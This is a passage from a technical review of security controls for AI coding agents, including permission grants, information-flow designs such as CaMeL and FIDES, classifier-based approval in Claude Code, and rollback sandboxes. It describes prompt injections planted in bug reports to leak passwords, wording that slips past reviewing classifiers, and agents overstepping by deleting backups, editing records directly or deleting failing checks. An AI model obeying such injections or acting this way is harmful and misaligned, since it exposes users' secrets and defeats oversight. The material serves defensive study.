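2. The agent tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract doesn't offer them.
3. The agent requests `serialization.py`. The contract offers this file on request, so PORTICO issues handles, which are temporary references for reading and writing it.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
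5. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

The handles act as revocable capabilities, as in the design that Miller, Yee and Shapiro defended. After a handle is revoked, the agent still has the file's name, but the name alone doesn't give it access.

PORTICO ends a grant only on evidence from outside the model, such as the result of a test that PORTICO started, and not on the model's statement that it has finished. An agent that edits the code could presumably prolong its access by keeping a test failing, so it helps that the grant in this example also ends when the agent moves to the next phase of work.

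To isolate the effect of expiry, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to reuse the old access, while the other version allowed them all. In six further cases, the agent tried to write through an old handle. PORTICO allowed none of these writes, and the other version allowed all six. These results mostly confirm that the mechanism works as designed. They don't show how often an agent would misuse old access in ordinary work.

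Expiry and narrow grants also prevent agents from completing some tasks. In 185 runs of ordinary coding tasks with Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model, the agent completed 161 under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed allowlist. When the agent had its initial permissions but couldn't request more, it completed 21%. In a separate test of 42 combinations of contracts and models on real projects, the agent completed 31 under PORTICO and all 42 under a version without expiry. Some contracts ended a grant too early and left the agent no trusted way to regain it.

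PORTICO controls only the calls that pass through it. After step 5, a test that the agent has edited could still open `serialization.py` directly if the operating system allowed it. Santos-Grueiro therefore presents PORTICO as an addition to a sandbox.

### Labels on data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), follows data from one tool call to the next. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two models, so that the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *ToolFence* (2026) describe how it works:

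1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the plan. It stores tool results in variables, and the privileged model doesn't see their contents.
3. When the plan needs something from a piece of text, a quarantined model reads the text and returns an answer. This model has no tools.
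4. The interpreter records which sources each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against a policy.

Text in a file can influence which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but it can't add steps to the plan.

Suppose the developer asks, "Find out why the test can't reach the database, and email Ana an explanation." A bug report describes the problem, and secrets.env holds the connection settings along with the password. The plan might be:

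```
report = read_file("bug_report.txt")
config = read_file("secrets.env")
answer = ask_quarantined("Why does the connection fail?", report, config)
send_email("ana@example.com", answer)
```

Assume that the developer and Ana may both read the bug report, while only the developer may read secrets.env. A stranger has added a line to the report asking for the password to appear in any explanation, and the quarantined model obeys. When the interpreter reaches the last line, it works out who may read the answer. A value made from several sources keeps only the readers they have in common:

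$$\{\text{developer}, \text{Ana}\} \cap \{\text{developer}\} = \{\text{developer}\}$$

The policy allows an email only if its recipient may read everything in it. Ana isn't a permitted reader, so the interpreter blocks the message. The stranger couldn't have redirected the email either, because the privileged model wrote Ana's address into the plan without reading the report.

The interpreter would also refuse if the answer were only "the port number is wrong", because that answer still came partly from secrets.env. The check depends on where a value came from, not on its content, which makes it reliable but also causes it to block harmless messages.

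### How much work CaMeL prevents

*AgentSys* (2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded against the undefended agent in 30.66% of cases and never against CaMeL. But without any attack, the undefended agent completed 63.54% of tasks and CaMeL 29.97%. The paper proposes a competing design, and its comparison used GPT-4o-mini, a small model. CaMeL would probably do better with a stronger one. With o4-mini-high, it completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in each of AgentDojo's four areas, according to figures that Odersky and colleagues take from the original CaMeL paper. *ToolFence* found CaMeL much slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

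AgentDojo may also overstate how well CaMeL works, because most of its tasks let the agent plan everything in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and CaMeL's completion rate fell sharply on them.

Debugging is also this kind of work, because the agent doesn't know which file to open until it has read the error message. The privileged model therefore can't write a useful plan at the start. It could write a very flexible plan, but that gives up much of the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a task in which the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a loop that could run any tool the instructions called for, and with policy checks off, an injection in the file succeeded. With the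 checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no data policies, and found that text one agent had treated as data could reach another as an instruction. In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately. No attacks succeeded when the agents passed data and instructions through separate channels.

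### FIDES and the spread of labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. It keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can choose its next step after seeing a result. Every message and tool result carries two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it came from a trusted source. Each tool call the model makes inherits the labels of everything already in the conversation. A typical policy blocks any action with serious consequences if the model has read untrusted text.

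FIDES puts a tool result into a hidden variable if reading it would add a restriction to the conversation. Without this step, the agent could do very little after opening its first email. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the policy checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when there was no attack:

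| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the lost work in three of the four areas. Many of the failures in banking were refusals the policy was designed to produce. For example, a task might ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the policy blocks the agent from scheduling a payment once it has read an untrusted file. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

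Running code makes the labels spread even faster. FIDES gives a tool's result the combined restrictions of its inputs and of everything the tool may read. The tests can read any file the developer can, so their output would get the strictest label, even if they printed only "ok". They may also print text from third-party libraries, so the output would count as untrusted. After reading the output of one test run, an agent could do almost nothing except report to the developer. Running the tests in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the project and dummy passwords would limit what they can read, and so loosen the restrictions on who may see the output.

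Developers can also relax the policy for very short answers. In FIDES, they can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and the policy may treat one such answer as harmless because it carries at most one bit of information. But 38 well-chosen questions could reveal a random password of eight lowercase letters.

FIDES doesn't stop an agent from leaking information through its choice of tools or the order in which it calls them. Costa and colleagues accept this because a policy that prevented such leaks would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had used a secret.

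### Capabilities that a compiler checks

Odersky and colleagues let the agent write programs in Scala, whose compiler can track capabilities and reject unsafe programs before they run. In their system, TACIT, a program can reach files only inside a block of code that receives a capability for one folder. The compiler rejects any program that would keep the capability after the block ends. It also rejects reflection, the feature that let code escape Python's sandboxes.

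TACIT wraps the contents of a secret file in a container called `Classified`. The agent's program can apply a function to the contents, but only if the function holds no capabilities, so it can't write a file or contact the network. The result stays in a container too. If the program prints it, the user sees the real value and the model sees four asterisks. For example, a program could check whether the password in `secrets.env` is long enough, and only the developer would see the answer. To summarise a secret document, the program has to use a second model that the developer trusts with the contents.

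The test gave two agents a project with a folder of secrets. Each agent went through 120 trials with injections and 11 with malicious requests, in which the user asked for the secrets directly or tried to trick the agent into revealing them. With the containers, neither agent leaked anything. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better-trained model, resisted every injection but leaked secrets in response to 2 malicious requests. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 3 injection trials and in response to 8 malicious requests.

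Agents performed about as well writing Scala as they did using ordinary tool calls. They did slightly better on simulated customer service, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with tool calls. But the compiler's guarantee doesn't cover external commands that a program starts, so TACIT relies on a list of permitted commands for those. The failing test needs `pytest`, which is an external command, so this design would protect the agent's own file handling and leave the test run to a sandbox.

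*LACUNA* (2026) also uses Scala. It lets the model call a tool only where the surrounding code provides the necessary capability.

### Mistakes in the policy

All of these designs enforce what someone has written down, including any mistakes. If the developer forgets to mark secrets.env as private, CaMeL will let the plan email it to Ana. Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of such mistakes by changing a contract. Leaving out a grant blocked legitimate work, and PORTICO enforced an incorrect grant as written.

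*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. Progent can check rules for errors, but writing rules by hand remains error-prone, and having a model write them helps less as agents get more tools. Li and colleagues gave agents an average of 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and found that Progent's completion rate fell sharply because accurate rules were hard to set.

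Rashidi reviewed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on how agents execute code and found that none of their enforcement mechanisms dealt with errors in writing the policy. Starting from a narrow policy is probably the best precaution available, for the same reason that allowlists fail more safely than denylists.

### Permitted but unwanted actions

A correct policy can still permit something the user would not have wanted. When Qu and colleagues asked four agents to tidy a folder, three deleted the only copy of some passwords. Any reasonable permission for that job would allow an agent to delete files in the folder.

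Claude Code took no overeager actions in those tests when the prompt stated what the user consented to. Without such a statement, a model that writes a policy from the prompt has to guess the limits. Rashidi found that none of the access-control or capability papers in the review addressed this problem. A rule can protect the backup if someone thinks to write it beforehand. Otherwise, a person or a second model has to judge whether the user intended the deletion.

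Attackers can also use calls that the permissions allow. For example, planted text can persuade an agent to buy one product over another when the user would accept either. The policy is supposed to allow such a purchase, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks of this kind.

### Permissions compared with sandboxes

Rashidi found that researchers test sandboxes and permission systems against attackers but almost never compare the two on a shared benchmark. Developers therefore have little evidence about how much protection a permission system would add to a well-configured sandbox.

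In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, which included 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, agents broke the rules in every run with full access, in 86% of runs inside a coarse sandbox, and in none with PORTICO. But the contract that PORTICO enforced also defined what counted as a violation, and the sandbox had no access to that contract. A sandbox configured for each task would presumably have done better. On 14 tasks in real Python projects without such temptations, no agent broke the rules, even with full access.

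## Approval by people and by classifier models

A sandbox that confines an agent to one folder applies the same rule to old build files as to the only copy of a password backup. If the user asks the agent to tidy the folder, a reviewer has to judge which deletions the user wanted. With approval, the harness holds a tool call until that reviewer, either a person or a second model, decides whether to let it run.

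The right decision about the same command can differ between sessions. Force-pushing, for example, overwrites the history of a shared code repository, which is a serious mistake if the user only asked for a bug fix but correct if the user asked the agent to rewrite the history.

### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but only 61% of its plans for whole tasks. Anthropic suspects that many people click through the prompts by reflex, a habit called approval fatigue.

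The two rates don't prove this. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design. A test of whether people notice danger has to show them dangerous commands.

Anthropic tested whether people would block dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

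| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, well below the rate at which they blocked commands overall.

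The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve commands from the start. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, since users learn that reading prompts is usually a waste of time if only one in a thousand is dangerous.

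The testers would probably have done better in their own projects than in this staged setting, because developers have more reason to read the prompt when their own code, passwords or databases are at risk. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Every test command was clearly dangerous, so the results are weak evidence of how people or the classifier would handle ambiguous ones. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the classifier's 89% is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. The gap between people and the classifier would probably shrink in real work, but it seems too wide to disappear.

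### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. According to Anthropic's documentation and its March 2026 engineering post, a tool call goes through roughly these steps:

1. The harness applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the harness checks whether the call uses a tool on its safe list, such as file search, or edits a file inside the project. It normally runs these calls without review, except for edits to protected files such as its own settings. Anthropic reasons that developers can review project edits through version control.
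3. Everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the call, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict.
5. If the verdict is to block, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block.
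6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again.

An unattended run may have nobody to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. A few false alarms therefore no longer end a long job, but an overeager agent has more chances to find a version of the action that the classifier allows.

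The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's instruction file for agents. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't lead the classifier to a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly approved the action.

The harness also removes tool outputs from the classifier's input, because prompt injections usually arrive in them. Suppose a bug report says to send the contents of secrets.env to a website "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier sees only an upload of passwords that the user never requested, and can block it without reading the report. The agent still has to read tool outputs, so a separate check scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

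Without the outputs, however, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123, a search may have shown that the job belongs to the user, or the agent may have guessed. Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and tool outputs, and the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

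The project's instruction file is a possible weak point. It often comes with the repository, so an attacker could use it to give instructions to both the agent and the classifier.

An agent can also delegate work to other agents. The delegating agent's instruction then replaces the user's message, which makes the whole task look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before handing it over, reviews each action, and checks the work again at the end.

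### What counts as consent

Anthropic's configuration guide sorts the classifier's rules into tiers. Hard rules block actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for them. A written exception or a user message that describes the exact action overrides a softer rule. For example, a user can authorise a force-push by writing "force-push this branch", but not with a general request like "clean up the repo".

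Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier then blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit, unlike a deny rule, can be lost if the harness drops that message when it shortens a long session.

The default rules block an agent from making a failing security test pass by deleting the check that fails. They allow the agent to read a project's `.env` file and send the credentials to the service they belong to, so a developer who wants `secrets.env` to stay unread still needs a separate rule or dummy passwords. If the developer has a narrow rule that allows `pytest`, the test run skips the classifier. The `classifyAllShell` setting closes this gap by suspending such rules.

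### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic published error rates for the two stages in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Ray describes this trade-off between missed harm and blocked work. The reasoning check removes most false alarms, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

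The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

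Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is overeager. Among 100,000 calls, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 overeager ones and about 400 harmless ones. The share of blocks that are correct would be

$$\frac{0.83 \times 100}{0.83 \times 100 + 0.004 \times 99{,}900} \approx 0.17$$

or about one in six. This is tolerable when the agent can simply try another approach. But a user who reviews the blocked actions would find that most of them were harmless, and might start approving those by reflex too.

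### Later tests

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In the part of the retest that used attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had already seen. Anthropic cautions that these attacks are more malicious than anything its models would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

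In a July 2026 evaluation, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios against auto mode ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Repeats of the same scenario aren't independent, however. If they always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the attacks' true success rate could be as high as about 4%.

The result is also weak evidence about how well the classifier works, because the same group of Anthropic models resisted nearly all attacks with permission checks switched off (an average of only 0.09% succeeded). A reviewer's effect is clearer in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

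Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This is the only result here that measures harm in real work, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Users chose their own mode, and people who approve each action by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, the percentages could differ even if the harm didn't.

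### The stress test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that an agent could misinterpret. They wrote 128 prompts covering four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might match, and how much was at stake. In one, a user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs. For each prompt, a fixed list defined which items the agent was authorised to act on.

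The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected items outside the authorised set. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%:

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Unauthorised actions blocked | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 64 | 27 | 70.3% |
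| All | 115 | 27 | 81.0% |

Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or 19.8%. The agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode on and 29.7% with permission checks off.

The 81% and 17% figures are compatible because they come from different kinds of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items close together, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and included only actions that somebody had noticed. The 81% also counts edits that the classifier never saw. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder, so the agent edited the records directly when it couldn't find the usual command.

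That part of the result depends heavily on the test's design. On most real clusters, editing a local file wouldn't cancel anyone's job. The gap matters more for projects whose files control live infrastructure, where a later step can apply an edit. The 70.3% is therefore a better measure of the classifier, although it too applies only to deliberately difficult requests.

Part of the difficulty may come from withholding tool outputs from the classifier. Auto mode allowed 94.4% of unauthorised actions, including file edits, when the prompt named a single target, but 77.6% when the prompt gave a broad description that matched many items. The mix of tasks explains some of this difference, but Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to how sweeping a command looks and doesn't check whether the user has a right to the specific target. It often can't check this because the information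 about who owns a job is in the withheld outputs.

The tests date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Its default rules now block actions on a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents built on various models also overstepped when operations requests left details open.

### Effects the command doesn't reveal

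A reviewer also needs to know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. They built 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

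With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode. Wu and colleagues had to use a different company's model as auto mode's classifier, so the second figure may not match the real product. But each dangerous task has the same request and command as its harmless twin, so any reviewer that sees only those can't tell the two tasks apart.

Their own system, CAPER, runs each command in an isolated container first and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. The same reviewing model did much better with this report:

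| | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with the full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Reviewer with the conversation and the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Better information reduced both kinds of error, which stricter instructions alone can't do. It would also help with the failing test. However, a malicious program could run harmlessly in the trial and do damage later. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt this way.

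### Classifiers and fixed limits

A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is still better than no control, and many users would otherwise have none. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. Someone has to adjust a sandbox when a job needs a new tool or website, while a classifier can often handle an unfamiliar request without new rules. Only a reviewer that considers the request could prevent the deletion of the password backup in the tidied folder.

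Fixed limits are better for preventing harm that must never happen. A sandbox without network access blocks every upload, however many times an agent tries, while a classifier might let a later attempt through. If a classifier missed 17% of attempts independently, at least one of three would get through about 43% of the time. In practice, a classifier that has blocked one version of an action will probably block a similar one, but an attacker can search for wording that works. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's testers misled the company's reviewing model into approving commands, and don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees.

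OpenAI therefore uses a sandbox as well as a reviewer. Codex runs most commands inside the sandbox, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions.

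This arrangement limits the damage when the reviewer makes a mistake, but the reviewer never checks what happens inside the sandbox. If Codex deletes the password backup from a folder it is allowed to write to, the reviewer does not check the deletion. Claude Code's classifier would normally check a shell command that deletes the backup, and its default rules block commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. The classifier might still treat the request to tidy the folder as consent.

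Developers can use Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode together. Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment. For the failing test, developers would then rely on the sandbox and dummy passwords to prevent a leak, and on the classifier to flag an unexpected deletion inside the project.

### Actions that still need a person

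Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The same reasoning applies to other actions that are hard to reverse and affect more than the agent's own workspace:

- deleting or restructuring data in a live database
- releasing new code to a live service
- overwriting shared code history
- giving a person or program wider access
- sending private data to a new recipient

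Classifiers are weakest when the request doesn't specify the exact target. A person who knows the system can check whether job abc123 belongs to a colleague, while the classifier may have only the job's name.

An ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the user before the classifier checks the command. But it has the usual weakness of rules that match a command's text. Keeping the production password out of the agent's environment is safer, because a person then has to carry out the final step.

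Human review works best when prompts are rare. If people are prompted only for a few serious actions, they have less reason to approve by reflex. Asking them to approve a plan first lets them object before the work starts. The prompt should show the real target and how much the action will change. Anthropic advises users reviewing a blocked action to read the command itself rather than the description beside it, which the agent or the tool wrote.

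The developer who leaves an agent with the failing test won't be there to answer approval prompts. If nobody has chosen a permission mode for an unattended run, current versions of Claude Code deny any call that needs approval unless a rule or other software allows it. The developer can let the agent repair and test the code overnight, then decide in the morning whether to release it.

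## Staging and undoing changes

Command filters, sandboxes and reviewers allow or block an action before it takes effect. A developer can also postpone the decision by letting the agent work on a copy of the files. The developer then reviews the changes and either merges them into the real project (a commit) or discards them (an abort).

Staging a program's changes so they can be undone is an older idea than language models. Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, in *Isolated Program Execution*, redirected an untrusted program's file changes to a store that other programs couldn't see. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2005), in *One-way Isolation*, let a program read the real machine but kept its writes separate, so people could try unfamiliar software and then keep or discard the result. Rashidi's review covers three systems that bring this kind of undo to coding agents: YoloFS, DeltaBox and a transactional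 sandbox.

### One test run on a staged copy

Copying a whole project before every command would be slow, so many of these systems use an overlay, which is a writable layer on top of the original files. Suppose the agent is repairing the failing test, and another test has a faulty clean-up step that deletes customers.csv, a file of sample data. The run goes roughly like this:

1. The harness puts an empty layer above the project. The files underneath no longer change, so they serve as a snapshot, a record of the project at that moment.
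2. The agent edits orders.py. The file system copies the file into the layer and changes only the copy, a technique called copy-on-write.
3. The agent runs `pytest`. The tests get orders.py from the layer and every unchanged file from the original project.
4. The clean-up step deletes customers.csv. The layer marks the name as deleted, so the tests can't see the file any more, but the original is still there.
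5. The harness compares the layer with the original and lists two changes: orders.py modified, customers.csv deleted.
6. The developer accepts the edit and rejects the deletion. The harness merges orders.py into the real project and discards the layer.

Let $B(p)$ be the original contents at path $p$, and $U(p)$ the layer's entry for that path, if it has one. The tests see

$$V(p) = \begin{cases} U(p) & \text{if the layer has an entry for } p \\ B(p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

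and the list of changes is $\{p : V(p) \neq B(p)\}$.

The merge can fail if the developer has edited orders.py in the meantime. Sun and colleagues point out that no system can guarantee an automatic merge unless it delays or blocks the user's own programs. If the merge fails, the agent can repeat the job on the new version, or the developer can combine the two edits by hand.

### Why the form of the command doesn't matter

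The list of changes depends only on the files before and after the run, so it includes the deletion of customers.csv no matter how the test deleted it. Staging also avoids a weakness of CAPER's trial runs, where a malicious program could do no harm in the trial and then do damage in the real run. With staging, the harness merges the changes the reviewer saw instead of running the program again.

The tools developers already have are less complete. Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the developer has told it to ignore, which often include files like secrets.env. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) compared ways of recovering from five scripted failures, over 15 trials. Restoring the project with git left a median of 73 differences, and the agent couldn't continue its work correctly in any trial. When git's clean-up command was added, the agent could continue in 12 of the 15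 trials, and the remaining failures involved file permissions that git doesn't restore. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rewind feature undoes edits made with the agent's file tools but not changes made by shell commands, so it wouldn't bring back customers.csv.

### YoloFS

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack is described in 207 of them, and the rest describe weaknesses. Of the 207, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was reported. The harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the report covered whether the user could recover.

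These percentages suggest that agents often fail to notice the damage they do. They don't show how often agents cause damage or how bad it usually is, because people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost scratch file.

YoloFS, the file system Zhong and colleagues built in response, stages changes across the whole disk, not only in the project. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else, but only the user can commit the changes. YoloFS records snapshots as marks in a log of changes, so file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. In an ordinary overlay, each snapshot adds a layer that the system may have to search.

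Reads need a different control, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. When a program tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user, who can save the answer as a rule for that path. In the paper's experiments, programs could open files inside the project without permission, so the developer would have to add a rule against reading secrets.env. That rule would cover every program the tests start.

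Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a style checker, also deleted or overwrote files it shouldn't have touched. Without YoloFS, the agent avoided the damage in one task, where it inspected the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for ordinary changes. For example, one installation script replaced two configuration files with production defaults, and the agent concluded this was expected.

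The changes in those three tasks were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But the test doesn't show whether a user would have noticed them, because no person took part. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and an unexpected deletion is much easier to spot in a project that small.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was almost the same. Codex also averaged 0.4. These figures cover only interruptions while the agent is working, not the time the user spends reviewing changes at the end.

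### Checkpoints in milliseconds

If undoing changes takes few computing resources, an agent can try several repairs from the same starting point and keep the best. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for this kind of search and for training models, where an agent may return to an earlier state dozens of times in one task.

Restoring the files isn't enough to undo a running program's changes, because the program also keeps information in memory. If only the files are rolled back, the program may rely on a file that no longer exists. DeltaBox therefore saves files and memory together, and saves only what has changed. In the searches that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the file system.

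For files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer and adds an empty one on top, and it rolls back by switching to an earlier set of layers. For memory, it makes a frozen duplicate of the process. The duplicate shares the original's memory at first, and the operating system copies a block only when one of them changes it. To roll back, DeltaBox starts a new process from the duplicate. Two other sandboxes in the comparison save the state of a whole virtual machine:

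| | Average time to save a checkpoint | Average time to roll back |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 milliseconds | 1.86 milliseconds |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 milliseconds | 643.9 milliseconds |
| E2B | 1,072 milliseconds | 424.7 milliseconds |

The searches averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 rollbacks each. At these speeds, an agent would wait about 40 seconds per search with either of the other sandboxes. With DeltaBox it would wait about 0.05 seconds, because DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent is already waiting for the model.

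DeltaBox can also save the state just before a test run, record the result, and then roll back. In the failing-test job, this would restore customers.csv even if no one noticed it was missing. But DeltaBox isn't a tool for reviewing an agent's work, and it doesn't restore files outside the project it manages.

### Rollback after an error

In database software, a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applies this to an agent's commands. If $S_t$ is the state of the files before command $C$, and $\Delta_C$ is the change it makes, then

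$$S_{t+1} = \begin{cases} S_t + \Delta_C & \text{if } C \text{ succeeds} \\ S_t & \text{if } C \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

Yan's prototype copies the project before running a command. If the command ends with an error code, the prototype restores the project from the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy. In Yan's tests, it restored the project after all 20 failures.

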